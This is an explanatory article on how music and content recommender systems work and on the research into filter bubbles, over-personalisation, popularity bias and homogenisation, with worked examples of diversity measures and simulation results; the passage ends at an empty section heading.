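# Filter bubbles, over-personalisation and bias amplification in music and content recommender systems

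## How recommender systems work and what they are accused of

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will play, click or watch. Music services use them to fill the home page, build daily playlists and choose the next track when the listener hasn't picked one. Video platforms, news apps and social feeds work the same way. On Yandex Music, a Russian subscription service, recommended tracks account for a large share of total listening time, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) by the service's engineers.

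Critics make two broad complaints about recommender systems. The first is that, by predicting from past behaviour, the software may keep giving people more of what they have already had. The second is that it may steer attention towards songs, artists and countries that already get most of it. Both complaints depend on how the software turns a record of past plays into a list of recommendations.

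### From a logged play to the next song

When a listener asks a smart speaker for music without naming an artist, genre or mood, the recommender relies on a log of past listening. At Yandex, each entry records the track, its artist and length, the fraction played and whether the listener pressed "like". Few of these signals are deliberate judgements. People mostly play music while doing something else, so engineers have to count a skip against a track and a full play in its favour, even though a track may have played to the end only because the listener had left the room.

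The classic way to get from one person's log to an unfamiliar song is collaborative filtering, which relies on other people's logs. If many people who play song A also play song B, then B is a good bet for someone who has so far played only A. Yandex's engineers score some of these pairs with a quantity called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(A, B) = log[ p(A, B) / (p(A) · p(B)) ] / −log p(A, B)

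Here p(A) is the probability that song A occurs in a user's listening log, and p(A, B) is the probability that both songs do. Suppose one listener in 100 plays A, one in 100 plays B, and one in 200 plays both. If the two songs were unrelated, about one listener in 10,000 would play both by chance, so the pair occurs fifty times as often as expected. The score is 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means the songs always occur together.

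Systems then represent such relationships as distances. An embedding gives each song a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that songs people use in similar ways lie close together. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes how Spotify built one. An algorithm called word2vec, originally a tool for analysing words in documents, used more than 850 million playlists to adjust the vectors until it could predict a song from the songs around it. Each vector had 40 numbers, which Spotify recomputed every day.

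Yandex models the similarity between tracks in two steps. It starts from the first 90 seconds of audio plus the title, artist and tags, then places tracks that listeners treat as interchangeable closer together. Most of the pairs used in the second step, 220 to 240 million, are songs that Yandex's existing recommender had served in the same response. Only 20 million come from co-listening. The new measure of similarity therefore partly reproduces the existing recommender's choices.

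Listeners have a position on the map too. Spotify's "taste profile" is the average of the vectors of the songs a person has played. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a live news recommender that likewise compresses each reader's clicked articles into one vector. It scores a candidate article by the dot product of its vector and the reader's, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In the team's experience of running it, a single vector may favour some topics over others. It also represents several unrelated interests poorly, because an average of, say, funk and Gregorian chant can land among songs that are neither.

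Spotify's catalogue held over 50 million songs in 2019, too many for a computationally heavy model to score at every request, so services first select a smaller set of candidates. Yandex used more than 15 candidate generators, each with a different method, followed by a quick pre-ranking model and a slower ranking model that drew on hundreds of features. In 2026 it tested a single model that performs all these steps. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026) briefly describes a different approach, used for Deezer's Daily Mix. The software builds a large graph of similar artists and, by design, matches each listener to clusters that suit them but differ from one another. It uses these clusters to fill five playlists of fifty tracks a day, balancing familiar songs and discoveries.

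The system then ranks the candidates, usually by predicted engagement. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model behind YouTube Music's home page predicts the click-through rate, watch time and several other responses for each item. A final layer combines the predictions into one list. Yandex also judged its new model by engagement. In a randomised test on smart speakers, active users rose by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%.

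The system then logs the listener's reaction. YouTube Music trains its model continuously on the past four weeks of data. At Yandex the median delay between a play and an updated model is 45 minutes. This completes a feedback loop. Items near the top collect plays because people see them, and the next round of training counts those plays as evidence for the same items. A song released yesterday has no such evidence, so it starts with a low predicted score even if the listener already follows the artist. Ranganathan and colleagues consider the mechanism well understood. Determining how much it necessarily narrows listening requires mathematical models and, ultimately, data.

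### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

The worry is older than music streaming. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every news wire and compose a newspaper "printed in an edition of one". Elon University keeps the passage in a collection of predictions. Negroponte welcomed this "Daily Me" but did not expect people to want it all the time. Another extract at Elon University describes a "Daily Us" alongside it and a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

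The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the Daily Me into a warning in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that free expression requires encounters that nobody chose in advance and experiences that many people share. According to a review in Nieman Reports, newspapers, magazines and broadcasters were supposed to supply the unplanned encounters. Sunstein's empirical claim was more modest than its later reputation. In an exchange of letters with Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Sunstein called the Daily Me a thought experiment and held that numerous people, though not necessarily most, were using the internet to narrow their horizons. The University of Chicago Law School's later *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* makes the bolder claim that, for many people, Negroponte's prediction "is coming true".

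In Sunstein's account, readers do the filtering themselves. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, described filtering by software that readers do not see, and called the result a "filter bubble" in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). The book opens with two of his friends, both educated, left-leaning women in the north-eastern United States, who searched for "BP" in the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw investment information, while the other saw news.

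The anecdote was widely repeated, but Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, objects that Pariser never clearly defined the concept, and cites three studies from 2018 in which people with different interests got largely overlapping search results. By then the debate had moved on to social media. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, identify several separate dangers in Pariser's book, among them fewer chance discoveries, indoctrination with one's own ideas, stronger confirmation bias and exposure mainly to attention-grabbing stories. Only the loss of discovery applies easily to music, since listening to a single genre may be dull but does not indoctrinate anyone.

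### What each charge means

A filter bubble forms when personalised selection narrows what a person is exposed to. Someone who searches for bluegrass, plays it and ignores everything else has a narrow taste. If the service registers someone's bluegrass plays and stops offering the folk and country they also used to enjoy, that is a filter bubble. The cause is hard to establish because the two cases can look identical in the listening log.

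An echo chamber most commonly means a group of like-minded people who reinforce one another's views. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and classed filter bubbles as an effect on individuals and echo chambers as an effect on the whole system. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) instead uses "echo chamber" for a change in a person's interests through repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" only for the limited selection on offer. Bruns defines an echo chamber by whom groups of users choose to connect with and a filter bubble by whom they choose to talk to, so a filter bubble in this sense does not require an algorithm.

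These differences explain much of why the research seems to disagree. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022) traced the conflicting results to the ambiguity of Pariser's original thesis. Albert and colleagues then coded 40 empirical studies and found that some tested for a bubble in the recommendations, some in what users did, and some in what users came to prefer. A service may recommend a wide range of music to a listener who plays the same three artists every day, in which case a study of exposure would find no bubble but a study of consumption might.

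Over-personalisation means tailoring recommendations so closely to past behaviour that the user is worse served than by a broader selection. Ranganathan and colleagues argue that a system that predicted replays perfectly would still fail people who want new releases and unfamiliar artists, and that over a long enough period even replays would suffer as engagement levelled off or fell. Repetition alone does not prove over-personalisation, because, as Yandex's engineers point out, a familiar track is often exactly what the listener wants. Whether a system over-personalises therefore depends on what the listener would have preferred, which a log of plays records only indirectly. Over-personalisation is also separate from the filter bubble, since a listener can be happy inside a bubble, or tired of the same fifty songs even though they span ten genres.

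Popularity bias is a system's tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. If hits make up 30% of a person's plays but 60% of their recommendations, the system has a popularity bias for that person. If hits make up 90% of both, it has none. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations for continuing playlists. This figure shows that the recommendations were concentrated, but to show popularity bias, one would also need to know how concentrated the listeners' own choices were.

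Bias amplification occurs when an imbalance is larger in the recommendations, or in later behaviour, than in the data the system learned from. Suppose women perform a quarter of the songs in the training data. A system that gives women a quarter of the recommendations reproduces the imbalance, and one that gives them a fifth amplifies it. Critics may object to both, but the two faults need different repairs.

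Homogenisation means that different users' consumption becomes more alike. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of songs that two people have both played divided by the number that at least one of them has played. If two listeners have each played ten songs and have two in common, their score is 2/18, or 0.11. If they later have five in common out of ten each, the score rises to 5/15, or 0.33.

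### Putting a number on variety

Studies mostly use three measures of variety, and the choice among them can change the answer.

Entropy is higher when a listener's plays are more varied. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of plays that goes to each song. One song played over and over gives 0 bits, two songs played equally often give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, runs the other way. It is 0 when every song gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 as plays pile up on a few. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, write it for one listener as

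G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2 d² w̄)

where wᵢ is the number of plays of song i, d the number of different songs the listener has played, and w̄ the average number of plays per song.

Neither formula accounts for how the songs sound. Anderson and colleagues compare a listener who divides their plays equally between two Beatles songs with one who divides them equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Entropy and Gini rate the two listeners as equally varied. To separate them, the Spotify team used a generalist-specialist score, which averages the song vectors in a listening history, weighted by plays, and then measures how closely the songs point in the direction of that average. The measure of closeness is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so a high score means narrow listening.

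Suppose the two Beatles songs have a cosine of 0.8, and the funk song and the chant have a cosine of 0. For two songs with equal plays, the score reduces to √((1 + c)/2), where c is their cosine. The first two rows of the table show Anderson and colleagues' two listeners, with ten plays each, and the other two rows vary the second listener's habits.

| Ten plays | Entropy (bits) | Gini | Similarity score |
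|---|---|---|---|
| Two Beatles songs, five plays each | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Funk song and chant, five plays each | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Funk song nine times, chant once | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Funk song ten times | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show how the Gini coefficient can be misleading. If a listener gives up the chant altogether, their coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0, because the formula covers only songs the person has played. The fall looks like a gain in variety, but entropy and the similarity score both reflect the loss.

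The similarity score is only as good as the map it is computed on, and on Spotify's map "similar" means roughly "often in the same playlists". If a service picks songs because they are close together on such a map, the selection will score as narrow on that map almost by construction. Counting by genre is a cruder remedy that also works on the example, where the Beatles listener then has an entropy of 0 and the funk-and-chant listener still has 1 bit. On real Spotify data the two measures usually agreed, but not always. The correlation between the similarity score and genre entropy was −0.77, negative because the scales run in opposite directions.

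### One listener and all listeners

All of this concerns individual diversity, which is how varied one user's consumption is. Collective diversity, which is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread across the catalogue, can move in the opposite direction.

Individual listeners can narrow their listening while the group's listening becomes more diverse. Suppose four listeners share a catalogue of twelve songs, and each plays the same four hits once. Each listener's entropy is 2 bits, and so is the group's, because its sixteen plays cover only those four songs. Each listener then leaves the hits for a different niche and plays two songs there, twice each. Individual entropy falls to 1 bit. The group's sixteen plays now cover eight niche songs evenly, so collective entropy rises to 3 bits, and the Gini coefficient over the full catalogue drops from 0.67 to 0.33.

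Each person can discover more music while the group converges on the same few hits. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) describes the extreme case, a system that shows every user the same five very different items. Milder versions occur in real data. In experiments in *Testing the Impact of Semantics and Structure on Recommendation Accuracy and Diversity* (2020), longer recommendation lists steadily increased the variety of item types for the average user, while the variety across all users could stagnate or fall. Researchers call this pattern the diversity paradox, although the two measures can move in opposite directions without contradiction.

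Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, define filter bubbles and homogenisation using two variances. They place every item on a line by genre, then measure how much users' average positions vary and how much a typical user's choices vary around their own average. Their filter bubble effect is the first variance divided by the second. If four listeners all play the same four hits, at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, their averages are identical and the effect is 0. If each listener instead plays two songs from a different niche, with the niches centred on those four positions and the songs half a step to either side, the variances are 1.25 and 0.25 and the effect is 5. Homogenisation is strongest when both variances are small, as when everyone plays the same two neighbouring songs. When both are large, listeners differ from one another and each still has varied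 tastes, so neither effect is much of a concern.

The ratio can rise merely because people become less similar to one another, even if nobody's own range has shrunk. If a filter bubble is defined as narrowed exposure, that rise would be a false positive.

### Narrower than what?

Whether a recommender narrows listening depends on what it is compared with, and studies choose different comparisons. Suppose a listener hears 40 artists in a month through algorithmic listening, meaning plays of tracks selected by the service's software. In the same month, the listener hears 60 artists through self-chosen plays, which start from a search, a personal library or a self-made playlist. A chart radio station would have supplied 25 artists, and the software supplied 30 in the same month a year earlier. The recommender is narrower than the listener's own choices, broader than radio and broader than it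 was a year earlier, and a researcher could accurately report any of these findings.

Anderson and colleagues compared algorithmic with self-chosen listening by the same people, which controls for differences between listeners. But as the Spotify team acknowledges, people may use the two for different purposes, turning to automatic playlists for more of the same and to search for exploration. Also, a song that a listener first heard in an automatic playlist and then saved to the library counts as self-chosen the next time it plays, so some of the variety in self-chosen listening may come from the recommender.

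The implicit comparison in Sunstein's argument is with radio and newspapers, which have a different problem. They give everyone the same selection, so people share many experiences but there is little diversity across the population. A popularity chart is the extreme case, and almost any personalised system will spread a population's listening more widely than a chart does.

Other researchers compare a system's recommendations with its earlier ones. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists several competing definitions, one of which requires "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". A service whose recommendations were always narrow would not meet this definition, while another might meet it just because its listeners settled into their tastes as they got older.

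Random assignment does not remove the problem either. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users of a live service to different versions of it, can show that one version caused narrower listening than another, but not how either compares with having no recommender, unless one group goes without. Even a simulation, where the researcher controls everything, can support two different conclusions. In the music simulations of Barlacchi and colleagues, users who followed recommendations more often ended with more varied consumption than users who followed them less, but at every rate of following, consumption became less varied over the months.

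## What models and simulations predict

A feedback loop can narrow what a listener hears, though it doesn't have to. Suppose a service chooses everything a listener hears, and the listener's plays are 60% genre A and 40% genre B. Each month, the service allots slots in proportion to the square of each genre's share of last month's plays. Genre A then gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69% of the slots. The listener plays what comes up, so genre A's share rises to 84% the next month and 96% the month after, although the listener's taste never changed.

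Squaring represents any system that favours its top prediction. A ranking model that rates A as the more likely hit puts A on top every time, rather than 60% of the time. Other rules give different results, as the table shows.

| How the service allots slots | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the square of past shares | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
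| By the square, with half of all plays self-chosen | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| By past shares | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| By the square root of past shares | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

In the second row, the listener still picks half the plays, always split 60/40. Genre A's share stops at 75% because the squaring rule then gives it 90% of the service's slots, which averages with the listener's 60% to 75%. It would stop there from any starting point. The listener's own choices limit the effect, so the service permanently exaggerates their preference for genre A but never fully determines what they play.

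Whether a loop narrows listening therefore depends on how strongly the system favours the leading genre and how much listening happens outside the system. It also depends on whether hearing a genre changes how much the listener likes it, a factor the table holds fixed.

### When exposure changes taste

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a DeepMind paper, models a user whose interests change in response to recommendations. Each item has an interest score, and the probability that the user clicks on it when recommended rises with the score: 50% at a score of 0 and 73% at a score of 1. A click raises the score by a small step, and not clicking lowers it by the same step. At 0 these changes cancel out on average, but at 1 clicks outnumber misses by nearly three to one, so the score tends to rise, which makes further clicks more likely. Scores below 0 tend to fall in the same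 way, so a mild dislike deepens.

The researchers call interest in an item degenerate when it moves without limit from its starting value. They prove that, under weak conditions, interest becomes degenerate for any item the system keeps showing forever. It is enough that interest always has a chance of rising when it is above some threshold and a chance of falling when it is below it. For interest to move away permanently, the size of each change must also be limited, and the average outward drift must stay above some fixed amount once interest is far enough from its starting value. If people's interests behave this way, a recommender that keeps showing an item can affect only how quickly interest in it degenerates.

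In the team's simulations, the user was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and the speed at which interests grew out of control varied a good deal between recommender systems. It was fastest under a system that had advance information about which items were most self-reinforcing. A system with exact information about the user's current interests came next, followed by two that had to learn from clicks and so used some recommendations to test items whose appeal was uncertain. Random selection was slowest. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

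Accuracy therefore speeds up the narrowing, but adding error did not always slow it. A little noise in the accurate system made interests run away faster, because it turned up items that were even more self-reinforcing. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. Steadily adding new items to the catalogue worked better. It stopped the runaway in the random system and both learning systems, because no single item came up often enough to sustain it. It did not stop the runaway in the two all-knowing systems at any growth rate the team tried.

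All of these results assume that the more a listener already likes something, the more their liking grows when they are shown it again. In the paper's simplest version, the next interest score is (1 + k) times the current one, plus a constant b. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, a score of 1 grows by 10% at each showing and reaches almost 10 after 24 showings. With k = −0.5 and b = 1, the same score rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. Interest levels off whenever k is between −2 and 0, whatever the recommender does. The theorems don't establish which values of k apply to real listeners.

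### When liking wears off

*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) summarises a formal model in which a listener's enjoyment of an unfamiliar style first rises with familiarity and then falls. Psychologists have documented this inverted U in responses to art. A service that measures only engagement cannot tell a great song from one that listeners happen to hear at the right stage of familiarity, or a bad song from one they need to hear a few more times.

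Short tests therefore reject music that listeners would later have preferred. Suppose listeners rate a new genre 3 out of 10 at first but 8 after thirty hearings, while they rate the genre they know 6. A service that ends its test after ten hearings keeps the familiar genre, and the ratings it has collected support that choice. Knight offers a reasonable thought experiment in which early hip-hop is tested in 1978 on listeners used to disco and funk. Platform tests usually run for weeks or months, but hip-hop took two decades to become the top-selling music in America.

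A service can also make its own forecasts come true. Suppose it expects every hit to fade within a month, and so plays each one as often as possible while it lasts. Listeners tire of the song within a month, as forecast, and the service's logs contain no evidence that it might have lasted a year at one play a week. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which predictions are accurate as long as the service continues the behaviour that produces them. In Knight's model, a platform reaches this equilibrium if it treats engagement as a fixed quality of the music and ignores its own part in making the music familiar. It can then predict very accurately while serving its listeners badly, so high accuracy does not rule out over-personalisation.

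Knight finds that moderate prediction error can raise listeners' long-run welfare, because mistakes give overplayed music a rest and let unfamiliar music build an audience. Too much error discards information, so welfare also follows an inverted U as error increases. The DeepMind team found that a little noise made matters worse, but their simulated users never tired of anything they had come to like, so a rest did not benefit them.

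Both models suggest that a bigger catalogue helps only if the recommender explores it. Knight argues that a bigger catalogue makes the problem worse, because a precise system can cycle through a narrow set of familiar items while good unfamiliar ones stay hidden. In the DeepMind simulations, a bigger catalogue slowed the runaway under the systems that explored and sped it up under the two that could choose items without exploring.

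### Listeners who narrow on their own

Both models focus on the recommender, but people may also narrow their listening without one. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) set out to explain why film viewers in an earlier study chose increasingly similar films even without recommendations. In their model, users have stable tastes but don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. Trying it also tells them something about similar items.

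In the model, items sit on a circle with similar ones side by side, and a good experience with one item leads users to choose similar items next. Suppose there are four items, a user expects a value of 0 from each, and neighbours' values have a correlation of 0.5. If the user tries one item and gets a value of 0.5, the best estimate becomes 0.25 for its two neighbours and 0.125 for the item opposite, so the user chooses a neighbour next.

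A bad first item may also keep the user nearby. If that item is worth −0.5, the user expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the item opposite it on the circle. A user who cares only about the average outcome therefore picks the opposite item. But trying the first item also reduced the uncertainty about its neighbours, whose variance is now 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the opposite item. A sufficiently cautious user therefore picks a neighbour, accepting a slightly worse expected outcome because it is more predictable.

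Aridor and his co-authors simulated users who each made 20 choices from 200 items arranged in a circle, with 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of settings. Some users had no recommendations. Others had a recommender that combined each item's value to people in general with the user's own beliefs. A third group had an oracle, whose recommendations were based on each user's exact enjoyment of every item. Without recommendations, users moved around the circle in smaller and smaller steps, and this effect was stronger among more cautious users. Users with recommendations ranged more widely, though less widely than those with the oracle. When the values of similar items were uncorrelated, the three groups behaved alike, because trying one item taught users nothing about the others.

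Recommendations also made users more alike. Everyone received the same information about which items were generally good, so they converged on the same parts of the circle. Some of this convergence benefited them. When people's tastes had a lot in common, even the oracle's users overlapped considerably, and users without recommendations overlapped less than would have been best for them.

Variety was a poor guide to welfare. Among users who had no recommendations and didn't mind risk, those with the most varied choices tended to be the worst off, because they jumped across the circle whenever they disliked what they found. Broad listening in a user's log may therefore mean that the user enjoys exploring or that they can't find anything good.

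This model is close to the best case for recommendation. The recommender starts with the general quality of every item and shows it to users accurately. It never learns from clicks, so there is no feedback loop on the software's side. Users also try each item only once, so the model excludes repeat listening, the most common thing people do with music.

### The diversity paradox

Aridor and colleagues found that individuals chose more widely while different people's choices overlapped more, a result close to the diversity paradox. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008) described that paradox in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, one of the first formal studies of how recommenders affect the distribution of sales.

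One model has two products, white and black, and a group of similar customers who arrive one at a time. With probability r, a customer follows the recommendation and buys whichever product the group has bought more of so far. Otherwise, the customer buys white with probability p. White's chance of a sale is therefore p(1 − r) + r when it leads and p(1 − r) when it trails. Its market share ends up at one of these two values.

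With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white finishes with 85% of sales in about 73% of histories. In the other 27%, black takes an early lead by chance, the recommender reinforces it, and white finishes with 35% even though most customers prefer white. With the 60/40 split in taste from the worked loop, and half of choices following recommendations, the same formulas give white 80% of sales in roughly three out of five histories and 30% in the rest. Under the squaring rule, white always ended at 75% because the recommender responded to the size of the lead. Here the leader gets every recommendation, however small its lead, so a few chance sales early on can decide the outcome.

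For most values of p and r, sales became more concentrated on average. The exceptions were mostly cases where nearly everyone preferred the same product and the recommender was very strong. Fleder and Hosanagar attribute these exceptions largely to the model's starting point, where every product has one sale, however unpopular it is.

Their more realistic simulation places 50 consumers and 50 products on a map, where consumers prefer products near them. They know many of the mainstream products in the middle and a few in their own neighbourhood. A recommendation makes a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more inclined to buy it. Without recommendations, the Gini coefficient of sales was 0.72, close to an estimate for the sales of debut albums. A basic collaborative filter raised it to 0.81. A version that gave popular products less weight, as many firms did, raised it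 only to 0.74, but still increased concentration in 84% of 1,000 runs.

Much of that increase came from the assumption that recommendations persuade consumers. When recommendations only informed consumers that a product existed, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%.

A recommender can introduce each customer to something new, so individual variety grows. But because it works from past sales, it cannot recommend products that hardly anyone has bought, and it introduces similar customers to the same things. Customers can therefore discover more while niche producers sell less. Fleder and Hosanagar add that sales may still become less concentrated where the recommender replaces a best-seller list.

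### Training on the system's own output

These models keep the learning part of the loop simple. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) examines what happens when a system is repeatedly retrained on behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. The paper simulates 100 users with fixed tastes, each of whom chooses one item per round and never chooses it again. Ten new items are added every round.

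The order of the list could steer the simulated users even though they knew their own tastes well. On average they could foresee 98% of an item's value to them, but the model multiplies that foreseen value by the item's rank to the power −0.8 to reflect the attention they paid to its position. An item in tenth place therefore had to be more than six times as valuable as the one at the top to be chosen over it.

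In one set of runs, the researchers trained each system once after 50 rounds and observed it for another 50. In the other, they began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. They paired each user with the one the system identified as most similar, then compared the overlap in what the two had consumed with the overlap under ideal recommendations. This baseline is sensible because people with similar tastes should share some favourites.

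When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every system except random selection made users more alike than their tastes justified. This excess similarity grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. The retrained systems ran for 90 rounds instead of 50, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because the effect of a single training was already fading.

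Recommending by popularity made randomly paired users most alike, and matching items to users by their attributes had the smallest effect. An average over all users would hide the losses of those who did worse than they would have with ideal recommendations. These users tended to be the ones whose behaviour had converged most on their neighbours'.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each round, the system gave every user a list, the simulated user picked a film from it, strongly favouring those near the top, and the simulation added that film to the user's profile with an estimated rating. They tested two forms of collaborative filtering and a plain list of the most popular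 films. Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list shrank.

The paper also includes a short derivation. Suppose a log holds 1,000 choices with an average popularity of 50, and the system adds 100 choices that are 20 points more popular. The new average is 50 + (100 × 20) / 1,100, or 51.8, and the next round of training starts from there. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the average choice in the log, which is the popularity bias itself. The simulation is better evidence because it let the algorithms produce their own lists.

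Greater popularity is not necessarily a problem, since a feedback loop can also bring a good film to more people. But it is difficult to distinguish popularity that comes from quality and popularity that the system created, according to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies.

Women made up 28% of the users, and their recorded genre preferences moved further from the starting point than men's did. The two groups' profiles also grew much more alike, mainly because women's profiles moved towards the average of the original, mostly male, population. Mansoury and colleagues attribute the difference to men's larger share of the ratings. Profile length may also explain part of it, because the women had rated about 144 films each and the men about 174, and the same number of additions changes a shorter profile more. Only the system's record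 of users' tastes changed in this experiment, because the simulated users could choose only films that the system recommended.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. Their simulated users can consume the same thing repeatedly and ignore the recommender, which retrains every month. They ran the simulation separately on Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 product categories and on listening records for 366 users of the music site Last.fm across 9,254 artists. Each simulation started from six months of real data and then ran for 24 simulated months. Each day, every simulated user made as many choices as the corresponding real person had.

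The adoption rate is the probability that a user chooses from the recommender's list of 20 items. The researchers tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight recommendation algorithms. The remaining choices came from a model of how people choose for themselves. It drew 40% of the options from what was popular with everyone that month, 40% from the user's own favourites and 20% at random from items the user had never tried.

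Under all eight algorithms, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their plays more evenly over the artists they had heard by the end of the two years. The effect was mild among Amazon shoppers, and with some algorithms it reversed at intermediate adoption rates. The two datasets differed more in their collective results. On Amazon, sales generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. Under one algorithm, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Similarity between shoppers more than doubled under three of the algorithms. On Last.fm, concentration changed little and similarity rose by at most 15%.

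A person's listening can become more even without becoming more varied, because the Gini coefficient leaves out artists the person has never played. Someone who plays 20 artists ten times each scores 0, while someone who gives half of 200 plays to one favourite and spreads the rest over 99 other artists scores about 0.5. Barlacchi and colleagues found that under SpectralCF, individual scores improved because people redistributed their plays among artists they already knew, and Last.fm artists gained almost no new listeners. Under ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to past choices, niche artists did gain new listeners.

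The team then tracked the results at each adoption rate month by month, and the earlier finding seemed to reverse. Individual Gini coefficients rose throughout the two years, on both datasets and at every rate. With higher adoption, the coefficients started lower but showed a similar rise. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume.

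They also ran the simulation at a rate of zero, where nobody takes a recommendation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, describes this setting as the pure user choice model. Individual diversity fell at a rate of zero too, so recommendations alone cannot explain the fall.

One possible cause is that the model of self-chosen behaviour contains its own feedback loop. Of the options a user considers, 80% are things that the user or everyone else already consumes a lot. The formula also gives popularity more weight for users whose consumption is more uneven. These users therefore choose more popular items, which can make their consumption more uneven still. The researchers assumed this behaviour and did not find it in the data, though real people may behave this way.

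The counting method is another possible cause. The individual Gini coefficient is calculated over a user's consumption history, which grows with every simulated month. For example, a listener who plays one favourite artist ten times a month and a different new artist once each month would score 0.41 in any single month. Calculated over the accumulated history, the score would rise to 0.58 after two months, 0.66 after three and 0.87 after 24, although the listener's habit had not changed and they had discovered 24 artists. This curve rises quickly and then gradually levels off, like the one reported for Last.fm. The paper includes no test that would separate this effect from a real narrowing, such as calculating the same curve from each month's plays alone.

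The 2025 paper, which used only the Amazon data, had drawn the opposite conclusion, that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. Depending on the algorithm, individual Gini coefficients at the end of the simulation were between 11% and 35% lower with full adoption than with none. Four months later, the same team called such gains illusory. Neither description quite fits. Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the effect of following recommendations, because everything else is equal, whereas comparing dates at the same adoption rate mixes the recommender's effect with that of habit and perhaps of counting. Last.fm users who followed recommendations ended the two years with more even listening than those who did not, even though diversity declined in both groups.

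### How much depends on the simulated user

The models disagree partly because they put different people in front of the recommender.

| Model | Can users repeat an item? | Can tastes change? | Can users choose without the recommender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* | Yes | Yes, clicks reinforce them | No |
| Fleder and Hosanagar, simulation | Yes | No, but users learn of new products | Yes |
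| Aridor and colleagues | No | No, but expectations change | Yes |
| Chaney and colleagues | No | No | Only through new items mixed into the list |
| Mansoury and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Yes | Choices partly follow past consumption | Yes, depending on the adoption rate |

Predictions about the individual listener are the most sensitive to these choices. Interest keeps growing if exposure increases liking, but stabilises if liking wears off. Recommendations broaden the choices of people who would otherwise stick to what they know, but can narrow the choices of people who would have explored. These results depend on psychological assumptions that none of the papers tested on listeners. A ban on repeats fits music particularly poorly because, as Mansoury and colleagues point out, people often play the same song again. They suggest lifting the restriction in later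 work.

The collective prediction holds under more varied assumptions. Choices converged on fewer items, or users became more alike, whether tastes were fixed or partly followed habit, and whether or not people could choose for themselves. This happens because most of these systems learn from what many people have already chosen. The size of the effect depends on the algorithm and the catalogue. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, similarity between users rose by 110% when they fully adopted the recommendations of an algorithm that recommended the 20 best-selling categories to everyone. It fell by 33% when they fully adopted those of the most accurate algorithm tested, so better prediction did not require people to become more alike in that simulation.

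## What listening records show about narrowing

The songs Spotify picks for a listener are usually more alike than the songs the listener picks. Anderson and colleagues found this in around 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people, recorded over the first 28 days of July 2019. It is the most direct sign in any listening record that recommendation narrows what people hear. Unlike the simulations, listening logs have no baseline in which nobody takes a recommendation, so the pattern is much easier to establish than its cause.

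### A month on Spotify

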